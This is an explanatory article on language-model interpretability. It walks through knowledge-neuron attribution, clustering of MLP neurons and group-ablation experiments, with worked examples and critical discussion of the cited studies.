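# Clustering neurons to find groups that jointly store a fact

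## What is a neuron in a language model, and what is a knowledge neuron?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. After the words "The capital of Ireland is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Dublin". It learned that fact during training, which stored it somewhere in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, have tried for several years to find out where. One well-known proposal is that a handful of small units, called neurons, store each fact. A later proposal is that neurons store facts in groups, which researchers can find by clustering, or sorting neurons into sets whose members are similar or strongly linked. Judging either proposal requires knowing what a neuron computes and how researchers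 decide that it is related to a fact.

### What an MLP neuron computes

Nearly all large language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the sum of the original token vector and all the layer outputs so far the residual stream. Attention layers move information between token positions, so in "The capital of Ireland is", the vector at "is" can come to contain information about Ireland. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, process each position separately. An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of such a layer.

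Each neuron has an input vector $k$ and an output vector $v$, both as long as the residual-stream vector $x$. The neuron takes the dot product of $k$ and $x$ (multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results), puts that number through a nonlinear function $f$, and adds the corresponding multiple of $v$ to the residual stream. For the layer as a whole, leaving aside constant terms and a rescaling of $x$ that most models perform first, this gives

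$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i .$$

The number $f(k_i\cdot x)$ is the neuron's activation. In older models, $f$ is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose $x=(1,2)$, $k=(3,-1)$ and $v=(0,4)$. The dot product is 1, ReLU leaves it at 1, and the neuron adds $(0,4)$. If $x$ were $(0,2)$, the dot product would be −2 and the neuron would add nothing.

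In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed viewing this sum as a memory. A neuron's input vector is a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and its output vector is the value that a match retrieves. They found some support for the claim about output vectors in the upper layers of their 16-layer model. They compared the token that each output vector favours most with the token that followed in the training text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two agreed for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is a small share but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers, agreement was close to zero.

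The LLaMA models and most of their successors use a slightly different neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out several gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two vectors on the input side, a gate vector $g$ and a linear input vector $u$. Its activation in the version with the name SwiGLU is

$$\mathrm{Swish}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

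Swish is similar to ReLU but smooth, so the first factor roughly determines whether the neuron is on, while the second determines how strongly it acts and with which sign. *LLaMA* (2023) reports replacing ReLU with SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated design, citing Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples.

The second factor lets a gated neuron add or subtract its output vector depending on the context, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Doubling $u$ and halving $v$ also changes nothing. The direction of a gated neuron's output vector is therefore partly arbitrary. Two neurons with opposite output vectors may have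 the same effect, and any comparison of gated neurons by their weights has to allow for this.

### From a fact to a probability

To test a model for a fact, researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), then turn it into a sentence with the object missing. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a set of test questions built this way. BERT, an older model that fills in gaps, gets a sentence with a blank for the object, while a model that writes from left to right gets a prompt that stops just before the object.

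The model computes the answer's probability from the final state of the residual stream at the position in question. It multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives every token a score. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results sum to 1. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, give a toy example with four tokens, whose scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. If a neuron adds 1, 1, 1 and 3 to the scores, the last token's probability rises to 0.93. If it adds 1 to all four, the probabilities stay the same. A neuron therefore helps an answer only by raising its score relative to the other tokens' scores, and how much it helps depends on what the other neurons have already added.

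### Integrated gradients

Gradients can miss neurons that contributed to a model's answer. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the answer's probability changes as the neuron's activation changes, and this rate can be zero even if the activation helped produce the answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, entirely because of $x$. But the function is flat beyond $x=1$, so at $x=2$ the gradient is zero, and a gradient-based score for $x$ would be zero too.

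Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to add up the gradients along the whole way from a neutral starting point, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the one-line example this gives the correct score, 1. In general, the inputs' scores add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

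Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the method to neurons in place of inputs. They take zero as the baseline, write $\bar w$ for the neuron's actual activation and $P(w)$ for the probability of the correct answer when one sets the activation to $w$, and define the attribution score as

$$\mathrm{Attr}=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha .$$

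A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Dai and colleagues use 20, but this example uses four. Suppose the activation is 2 and the answer's probability depends on it as $P(w)=1/(1+e^{-(3w-3)})$, a curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. At activations of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the slopes are about 0.45, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.14. Their average is 0.445, and multiplying it by the activation gives a score of 0.89. Multiplying the activation by the slope at the end point alone would give only about 0.27.

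The score of 0.89 is close to the actual change in the answer's probability, which rises by 0.91, from 0.047 with the neuron at zero to 0.953 with the neuron at 2. They are close because Dai and colleagues' formula varies one neuron while holding all the others fixed, so the exact integral equals the probability with the neuron at its original value minus the probability with it at zero. The attribution score therefore estimates how much the answer's probability would change if one switched off only that neuron.

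For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep every neuron whose score exceeds a threshold of 0.2 times the highest score. If the highest score is 0.30, the threshold is 0.06, so a neuron scoring 0.12 is kept and one scoring 0.05 is dropped. Some of the kept neurons may relate to the prompt's wording rather than to the fact, so Dai and colleagues repeat the procedure with several differently worded prompts for the same fact. The fact's knowledge neurons are those kept for a large share of the prompts.

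### The original experiment

The model was BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. The facts came from PARAREL, a collection of paraphrased prompts that covers 27,738 facts in 34 relations. It contains 253,448 prompts, with between eight and nine wordings per relation on average. For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same pipeline with a cruder score, the neuron's activation alone.

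| | Attribution score | Bare activation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
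| Average activation, web text with subject and object | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation, web text with the subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |

The percentages are relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.355, not to 0.21. Most of the knowledge neurons were in the top layers. The fact about Ireland's capital had two, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10. The web sentences that activated them most stated that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, while sentences that only mentioned both names activated them only weakly.

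Dai and colleagues also tried to edit facts. For each of ten facts per relation, they changed the output vectors of about four knowledge neurons by subtracting the vector of the old answer and adding eight times the vector of a new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons in the same way. In a second experiment, they zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often among the facts of one relation. When that relation was place of birth, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the right words) rose from 1,450 to 2,996 on that relation, but only from 120.3 to 121.6 on other relations.

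They concluded from all this that MLP layers store factual knowledge as memories and that knowledge neurons express it, a claim now known as the knowledge-neuron thesis. Others have since disputed the thesis. *Darkness Visible* (2026), for example, reports that the method identifies largely the same neurons for quite different facts. Researchers still use the method. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) applies it to grammar in Llama 3, and *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies it to social bias.

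Dai and colleagues got a figure of about four neurons per fact because they adjusted the share of prompts in which a neuron had to appear, in steps of five percentage points, until the average number per fact was between two and five. With a looser rule, BERT would have had more knowledge neurons per fact. The fall of 29% after zeroing is also roughly what one should expect, because the attribution score selects neurons for that effect. The activations on web text are better evidence, because the researchers didn't use those sentences to choose the neurons.

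### What clustering is

Attribution produces a list of neurons, each with a score. Clustering divides a collection of objects into groups. It requires choosing a measure of distance or similarity, an algorithm that uses this measure to form groups, and a setting that fixes the number or size of the groups. Each choice can change the result.

Clustering neurons requires a measure of how similar they are. Suppose that, on three prompts, neuron A has activations (1, 0, 2), B has (10, 0, 20) and C has (1, 1, 1). By straight-line distance, A is close to C (1.4) and far from B (20.1). Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, is 1 for A and B, the maximum, but only 0.77 for A and C. Whether A belongs with B or with C depends on whether one cares about the strength or the pattern of activation.

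The choice of algorithm also affects the groups. For example, a hierarchical method might start with four neurons at 0, 2, 5 and 9 on a line and repeatedly merge the two nearest groups until two remain. Measuring the distance between groups by their closest members gives {0, 2, 5} and {9}, while measuring it by their farthest members gives {0, 2} and {5, 9}. K-means searches for a fixed number of centres and assigns each object to the nearest one. Community detection works on a graph, a network of nodes and links, and searches for sets of nodes that are densely linked to one another.

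The number of groups depends on the method's settings. With the closest-member rule, merging can be set to stop once the nearest groups are more than a certain distance apart. A limit of 2.5 gives three groups, a limit of 3.5 gives two, and a limit of 4.5 gives one. In k-means, the corresponding setting is the number of centres. If it is set to ten, k-means will return ten groups even from random noise, so an algorithm producing clusters is no evidence that the neurons come in clusters.

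### Why look at groups at all?

A single neuron is a poor unit for storing a fact because it usually responds to many different inputs. Geva and colleagues picked 160 neurons at random from their model, collected the 25 training texts that activated each one most, and asked graduate students in natural language processing to describe what the texts had in common. The students found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average. For instance, one neuron in layer 6 responded both to text about the military and to text ending in "base" or "bases".

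Conversely, many neurons take part in any one prediction. In the same model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every individual neuron in it. Yu and Ananiadou found something similar for factual questions in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers. When they set the ten MLP neurons that contributed most to each answer to zero, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2%. That is a large drop for ten neurons out of about 350,000, but over two-fifths of the original probability remained.

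Scoring each neuron separately cannot show how neurons depend on one another. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, both may score close to zero, because switching one off leaves the other active. Two neurons that have an effect only in combination may both score high. To tell such cases apart, one has to test several neurons as a group.

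## What does removing a group of neurons show that removing one neuron does not?

To remove a neuron, researchers run the model on a prompt, replace the neuron's activation with zero or another fixed value, and compute the rest as usual. This is called ablation, and doing it to several neurons in the same run is called group ablation. Group ablation makes it possible to define joint storage in a testable way. A group of neurons stores a fact jointly if removing the whole group damages the model's prediction of that fact, and the damage is not just the sum of the damage from removing each neuron alone.

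### Four ways for two neurons to share a fact

In this example, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 with neurons A and B intact. The table lists invented probabilities of the same answer after ablation, for four arrangements.

| Case | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.70 | No change |
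| Contributions add | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | No change |
| Either one enough | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.10 | +0.67 | No change |
| Degenerate | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.10 | +0.67 | A second fact falls to 0.20 without A, a third to 0.25 without B |

The interaction is the damage from removing both neurons, minus the damage from removing each alone. If $D$ stands for the fall in the answer's probability, then

$$I(A,B)=D(\{A,B\})-D(\{A\})-D(\{B\}).$$

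When the answer needs both neurons, removing either one causes the full loss, so adding the two single-ablation losses counts the same loss twice and the interaction is negative (0.70 − 0.70 − 0.70 = −0.70). When the neurons' contributions add, the interaction is zero, and the single ablations are enough to predict the effect of removing both. When either neuron is enough, removing just one has almost no effect (0.02 and 0.01) and the interaction is large and positive, so group ablation is most needed in this case.

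Degeneracy looks the same as redundancy if one tests only a single fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, took the term from biology, where it refers to different structures that can do the same job. In their illustration, a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2, or neurons 3, 4 and 5, makes little difference, but suppressing all five together causes a large drop. They distinguish this from redundancy because each set may also serve facts that the other doesn't, so deleting either set could impair those facts. To establish that, one has to remove each set and test other facts.

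Group ablation alone cannot distinguish these cases either. For example, Dai and colleagues got their 29% fall by zeroing all of a fact's knowledge neurons at once, and that result is compatible with every row of the table.

The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure damage. Suppose the answer's score is 6 points above that of its only rival, and A and B each contribute 3 of those points. Their contributions add exactly, so the interaction in scores is zero. But softmax turns a lead of 6 into a probability of 0.998, a lead of 3 into 0.953 and a lead of 0 into 0.500. Removing one neuron therefore lowers the probability by about 0.045 and removing both lowers it by 0.498, which gives an interaction of +0.41. This interaction arises because the model had a bigger lead than it needed, not because A and B back each other up. A positive interaction in probabilities is good evidence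 of backup only if it remains when the calculation is repeated with scores.

### Necessary and sufficient groups

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, test groups of MLP neurons in two directions: they remove the group and keep everything else, or they keep the group and remove the other MLP neurons in the same layers. They measure the result by KL divergence, which compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before ablation, $p$, with the distribution afterwards, $q$:

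$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

It is zero if nothing changes. With only two possible tokens, changing their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.37, and reversing them to 0.1 and 0.9 gives 1.76.

A group counts as necessary on a prompt if setting its neurons to zero produces a KL divergence of at least 0.7. It counts as sufficient if setting the other MLP neurons in the tested layers to zero produces at most 0.2. Shilov and colleagues also require that setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero produces at least 0.7. Otherwise, a group in layers that don't matter for the prompt would pass the sufficiency test by default. In both the sufficiency test and this additional check, they leave unchanged a few "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important for more than 20% of prompts.

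A neuron can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, as when either of two neurons is enough. It can also be necessary without being sufficient, as when the answer needs both. During the sufficiency test, the attention layers and the MLP neurons in all other layers run as usual, so a sufficient group can make up for the loss of the other neurons in its own layers but could not produce the answer alone.

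### Six neurons that make the next word begin with a vowel

The best-documented example is a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers. Shilov and colleagues found the group by clustering neurons that tend to matter on the same prompts. The neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, make the word after "an" begin with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's most likely next word is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Removing the group makes "crucial" the most likely word, with a probability of 0.33. The example clearly shows what joint storage would look like, although it involves grammar rather than a fact about the world.

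To check the group's role, Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed its tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. They then kept only the six and four always-on neurons, removing the rest of the 86,016 in those layers, and the median was 0.053. When they removed the six as well, leaving only the four always-on neurons, it was 3.15. This is less than the 4.99 from removing the six alone, even though more neurons were removed, so the other neurons in these layers may push towards the wrong words once the group is gone.

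None of this shows how each of the six neurons contributes. To find out, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts. Each time, they set the other MLP neurons in the six layers to zero, except the always-on ones.

| Neurons removed from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
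| All except layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing the whole group raises the KL divergence by 4.50. The increases from removing each of the six neurons alone add up to at most about 0.06, so removing one neuron at a time would have missed almost all of the effect. With KL divergence in place of lost probability, the interaction formula gives at least 0.57 for the neurons in layers 5 and 14.

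The neuron in layer 14 gives the most striking result. Removing it from the full group makes almost no difference, but when it is the only member left, the divergence falls from 4.56 to 0.68, more than the other single-neuron results would suggest. A neuron's importance depends on which others are present, so no single number could capture it.

Shilov and colleagues describe the arrangement as "redundant voting", in which the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another. The results fit this description, but they might also fit contributions that simply add up, because KL divergence barely changes while the right words are well ahead and rises quickly once they are not, as in the softmax example. Shilov and colleagues drew the 100 prompts from those on which the group had already passed the necessity and sufficiency tests, so the low value for the intact group is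 partly a result of the selection. The selection is less likely to explain the contrast between removing one neuron and removing several, because it only concerned the group as a whole.

Another group, made up of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, depends largely on one neuron. The group copies names from earlier in the text. Given a passage about malware that disguises itself as "Delta.exe", the model continues "should check the" with "Delta", but without the group it continues with "location". In the subset test, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the older method of removing neurons one at a time would have worked here. Clusters can range from six neurons that nearly substitute for one another to one indispensable neuron grouped with six others, and the only way to tell is to ablate parts of the cluster.

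### Why the comparison group matters

Six random neurons are a weak comparison, because most neurons have little effect on any particular prompt. A fairer comparison is a random group with as many neurons as the cluster, in the same layers. Shilov and colleagues built such groups by shuffling neurons between their clusters within each layer, so the shuffled groups still consist of neurons identified as important by attribution.

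They then counted the prompts on which at least one group passed all the tests. The real clusters reached 9.94% and the shuffled ones 2.91%. Clustering clearly adds something, but the shuffled groups still had more than a quarter of the real clusters' coverage. One likely reason is that a single strong neuron can be enough for its group to pass. If the indispensable copying neuron from layer 23 were grouped with six unrelated neurons, that group would probably look necessary on copying prompts too. The natural way to test a claim about one particular cluster is to draw many matched groups and count how many do as much damage when removed.

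### Is the damage selective?

Removing a group of neurons may harm everything else as well as one fact, in which case the group's role is more general than storing that fact. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for selective damage across 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks involved language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning.

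Each test item was a pair of similar prompts with different answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". For every neuron, Han and colleagues multiplied the difference between its activations on the two prompts by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. They kept the top 0.1% for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Then they ran the model on a different task and gave these neurons the activations they would have had on the other prompt of the pair. Because they always chose the neurons on one task and measured the damage on another, their result avoids the circularity of Dai and colleagues' 29% fall.

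| Source of the neurons | Loss of accuracy, other tasks in the same domain | Loss of accuracy, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
| All tasks | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

The difference was statistically significant in three of the four domains, but not in social reasoning (p = 0.074). All six models showed the overall pattern.

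The comparison is demanding because both columns involve the same number of neurons, all of them important for some task. But the tasks within a domain can be very similar. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic in various formats, and seven of the physical ones use the same prompt template, so some of the damage within a domain may come from shared wording or format. Han and colleagues found that prompt similarity could not fully explain the overlap between tasks' neurons, but they did not check whether it could explain the ablation results. Their groups are also lists of high-scoring neurons rather than clusters, and a domain such as physical reasoning is much broader than one fact. The experiment is evidence that group ablation can be selective, but it leaves open whether ablation can be selective for individual facts.

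### Larger groups do more damage

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with longer and shorter lists of neurons in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 1.77 million MLP neurons.

| Share of neurons removed | Approximate number | Loss, same domain | Loss, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 900 | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 18,000 | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
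| 5% | 88,000 | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Removing the neurons on the shortest list did about 13 times as much damage within the domain as outside it, but for the longest list the ratio was less than three. Part of the reason is that longer lists have more neurons in common, but removing 88,000 neurons that matter for something will hurt a model on most tasks anyway. Ranking clusters by raw damage is therefore misleading. A cluster of 60 neurons that lowers a fact's probability by 0.3 may be less remarkable than a cluster of six that lowers it by 0.2, and checking this requires matched random groups of 60 and of six.

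### What to put in a neuron's place

Zero is a convenient replacement value, but it isn't always neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 1.8 and 2.2 on all ordinary text. It carries hardly any information about the prompt, yet setting it to zero removes about two units of its output vector, which were present when the later layers were trained. The model may then fail because its internal state is unlike any that occurred in training. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average over a body of text, about 2 in this case, and so removes only the variation. But giving many neurons their average values at once can also produce a combination that no real text would.

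Han and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation with their own method, which borrows activations from a prompt with a different answer. These are the losses of accuracy within each domain for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Domain | Borrowed activations | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
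| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

All three methods did more damage within a domain than outside it, so the finding of selectivity doesn't depend on which one is used, but the amount of damage varies, by a factor of eight for physical reasoning. Borrowed activations do the most harm because they contain evidence for a wrong answer, whereas a zero or an average only removes evidence for the right one. Neither zero nor mean ablation consistently does more damage than the other, so one cannot correct for the use of zeros by assuming that they always exaggerate the effect.

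Shilov and colleagues set the removed neurons to zero in every experiment. This is more of a concern for their necessity results than their sufficiency results, because an unnatural internal state would normally spoil a prediction rather than preserve it. In the "an" experiment, the model did well with about 86,000 neurons at zero as long as the six were working, so the zeros themselves are unlikely to have caused most of the damage when the six were removed too.

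### Later layers can compensate

Ablation can also understate a component's role. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence of this for whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts.

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as large because the later layers lose an input they may depend on.

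The later layers were making up for the loss. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally push the preferred token's score down, also pushed it down less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that directly contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3. This happened even though DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backup. McGrath and colleagues concluded that a weak ablation effect does not prove that a component is unimportant.

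More recent work suggests that neighbouring layers adjust to each other all the time. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averages about −0.2. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution made the next layer add something in the same direction instead, especially in the early layers. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a layer entirely puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this compensation may have a different cause from the ordinary cancelling.

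Both studies removed whole layers, and removing a handful of neurons may trigger much weaker compensation. Still, their results suggest two explanations for cases where either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer. Both neurons may always support the answer, with one being surplus, or the second, in a later layer, may become active only when the first is missing. The answer's probability after ablation would be the same in both cases. One can tell them apart by recording the second neuron's activation before and after removing the first, much as McGrath and colleagues did with layers. Group ablation prevents this compensation only if the group includes the neurons that compensate. Otherwise, a group may appear unnecessary even if the model normally relies on it entirely to produce the answer.

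### The number of subsets doubles with every neuron

Testing every subset is feasible only for small groups. Six neurons have 64 subsets, seven have 128, and 20 have more than a million. Shilov and colleagues allow clusters of up to 128 neurons, and a cluster of that size has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ subsets.

Chen and colleagues therefore searched only for pairs. They suppressed each knowledge neuron separately, kept those that made little difference, and then suppressed these two at a time to look for pairs that made a large difference together. For ten neurons, this means testing at most 45 pairs instead of 1,024 subsets. However, the search cannot find backup among three or more neurons. If any one of three neurons is enough to produce the answer, suppressing two of them leaves the third in place, so none of the three pairs makes much difference.

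## How are neurons grouped by what they do?

Researchers can't test every possible group of neurons, so they need a way to pick promising ones to ablate. One option is to run the model on many texts and group neurons that behave similarly. Neurons can count as similar if they are active on the same texts, have similar scores for some concept, or repeatedly matter for the same predictions. The choice of criterion affects which groups emerge and whether removing them changes the model's answers.

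### Neurons that are active on the same texts

The usual measure of similar activity is correlation. Write $a_i(k)$ for neuron $i$'s activation on text $k$ and $\bar a_i$ for its average over all the texts. The correlation between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k (a_i(k)-\bar a_i)(a_j(k)-\bar a_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_i(k)-\bar a_i)^2\,\sum_k (a_j(k)-\bar a_j)^2}} .$$

It runs from −1 to 1. Here are the activations of four invented neurons on four texts:

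| Neuron | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A's activations differ from their average by −2, −1, 0 and 3, and B's by −4, −2, 0 and 6, so the two rise and fall together even though B is always far more active. D's differ from their average by 1, −2, 1 and 0, and multiplying each of these by A's corresponding difference and adding the results gives zero. Without subtracting the averages first, cosine similarity would give A and D a value of 0.62, because neither neuron ever has a negative activation.

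Suppose neuron B is high when neuron A is high, and neuron C is high when A is low. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) takes the absolute value of the correlation, so B and C count as equally similar to A. This makes sense for gated neurons in particular, because the signs of their activations and the directions of their output vectors are partly arbitrary.

Computing the correlation of every pair is expensive in a large model. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, which makes about 105 billion pairs.

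### Sorting neurons and texts together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sort neurons and texts at the same time instead of comparing pairs. Each module they look for consists of a set of neurons and a set of texts on which those neurons are unusually active. They used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 8,400 chatbot requests divided equally among seven categories: coding, maths, linguistics, general knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They formed the modules on 7,000 of these requests and kept the other 1,400 for testing.

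For each neuron and text, they average the size of the activation, ignoring its sign, over the text's tokens. They then convert the averages into z-scores, which state how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the neuron's own mean. Otherwise, neurons that are strongly active on every text would dominate. If $A_{ij}$ is the z-score of neuron $i$ on text $j$, and module $k$ has neurons $U_k$ and texts $S_k$, the algorithm tries to maximise

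$$\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_k|U_k||S_k|}\;\times\;\frac{K}{\sum_k 1/(|U_k||S_k|)} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of modules. The first factor is the average z-score inside the modules. The second is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, counting size as neurons times texts, and it rewards modules of similar size. Two modules with two neurons and two texts each have sizes of 4 and 4, so the second factor is 4. If one module has three neurons and three texts and the other has one of each, the sizes are 9 and 1, and the factor falls to 1.8. The lopsided arrangement would need more than twice the average activity to win.

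The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering, such as one produced by k-means. It then moves each neuron in turn to the module where it raises the total most, does the same with the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. Every neuron ends up in exactly one module.

With ten modules in the largest model, this reached a total of 25.2 million, compared with 16.9 million for the best of five standard clustering methods. The gap is unsurprising because none of the five tries to maximise this quantity. A more informative test uses the modules to predict a text's category. Yu and colleagues describe each text by the average activity of each module, train a simple classifier on these numbers, and test it on the held-out texts. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for the largest model. Guessing would get about 14%.

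| Number of modules | New method | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

The modules clearly contain information about the kind of text, and somewhat more than ordinary clusters do. But the comparison doesn't include random groups of neurons, so it's unclear how much of the accuracy depends on clustering. Yu and colleagues also didn't remove any modules to test whether the model depends on them.

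Yu and colleagues named the modules by asking a language model what the texts that most activated each one had in common. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a module for algorithmic programming at $K=10$ was replaced at $K=20$ by several narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code and one for software and system programming. A general writing module became three, for creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues regard this as evidence of a hierarchy in the model.

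The evidence for a hierarchy is fairly weak. The objective favours modules of equal size, so doubling their number will break up the large ones whether or not the model has a hierarchy. The clusterings for different values of $K$ are also separate, so the creative-writing neurons need not come from the old writing module. Yu and colleagues infer the splits from the labels and coloured maps of the neurons, but counting the neurons shared by the old and new modules would be a more direct check.

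These modules are also much too large to correspond to a single fact. With ten modules, a typical one in the largest model has about 50,000 neurons. Some modules seem to reflect the form of a request more than its content, since one set of five labels included "Short, Direct Queries" and one for text in languages other than English.

### Does shared activity mean shared work?

Neurons that are active together may not be working together. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) lists three possibilities for a group of units with similar activity. The units may perform a function jointly. They may respond to the same earlier signal but contribute little to the output. Or they may all add a similar signal that the rest of the network cancels out, in which case removing them could help.

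Xu tested this on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Xu clustered heads that tend to focus strongly on the same prompts, then ablated a cluster. In OLMo 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, one cluster had five heads, all in the first layer. Removing them increased the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 1.85 on prompts with a repeated pattern. Removing all 16 heads in the layer increased it by 1.78, and removing five random heads from the layer increased it by 0.60 on average. But Xu drew only five random sets, and their effects varied widely. The intact model also got just 1% of these prompts right.

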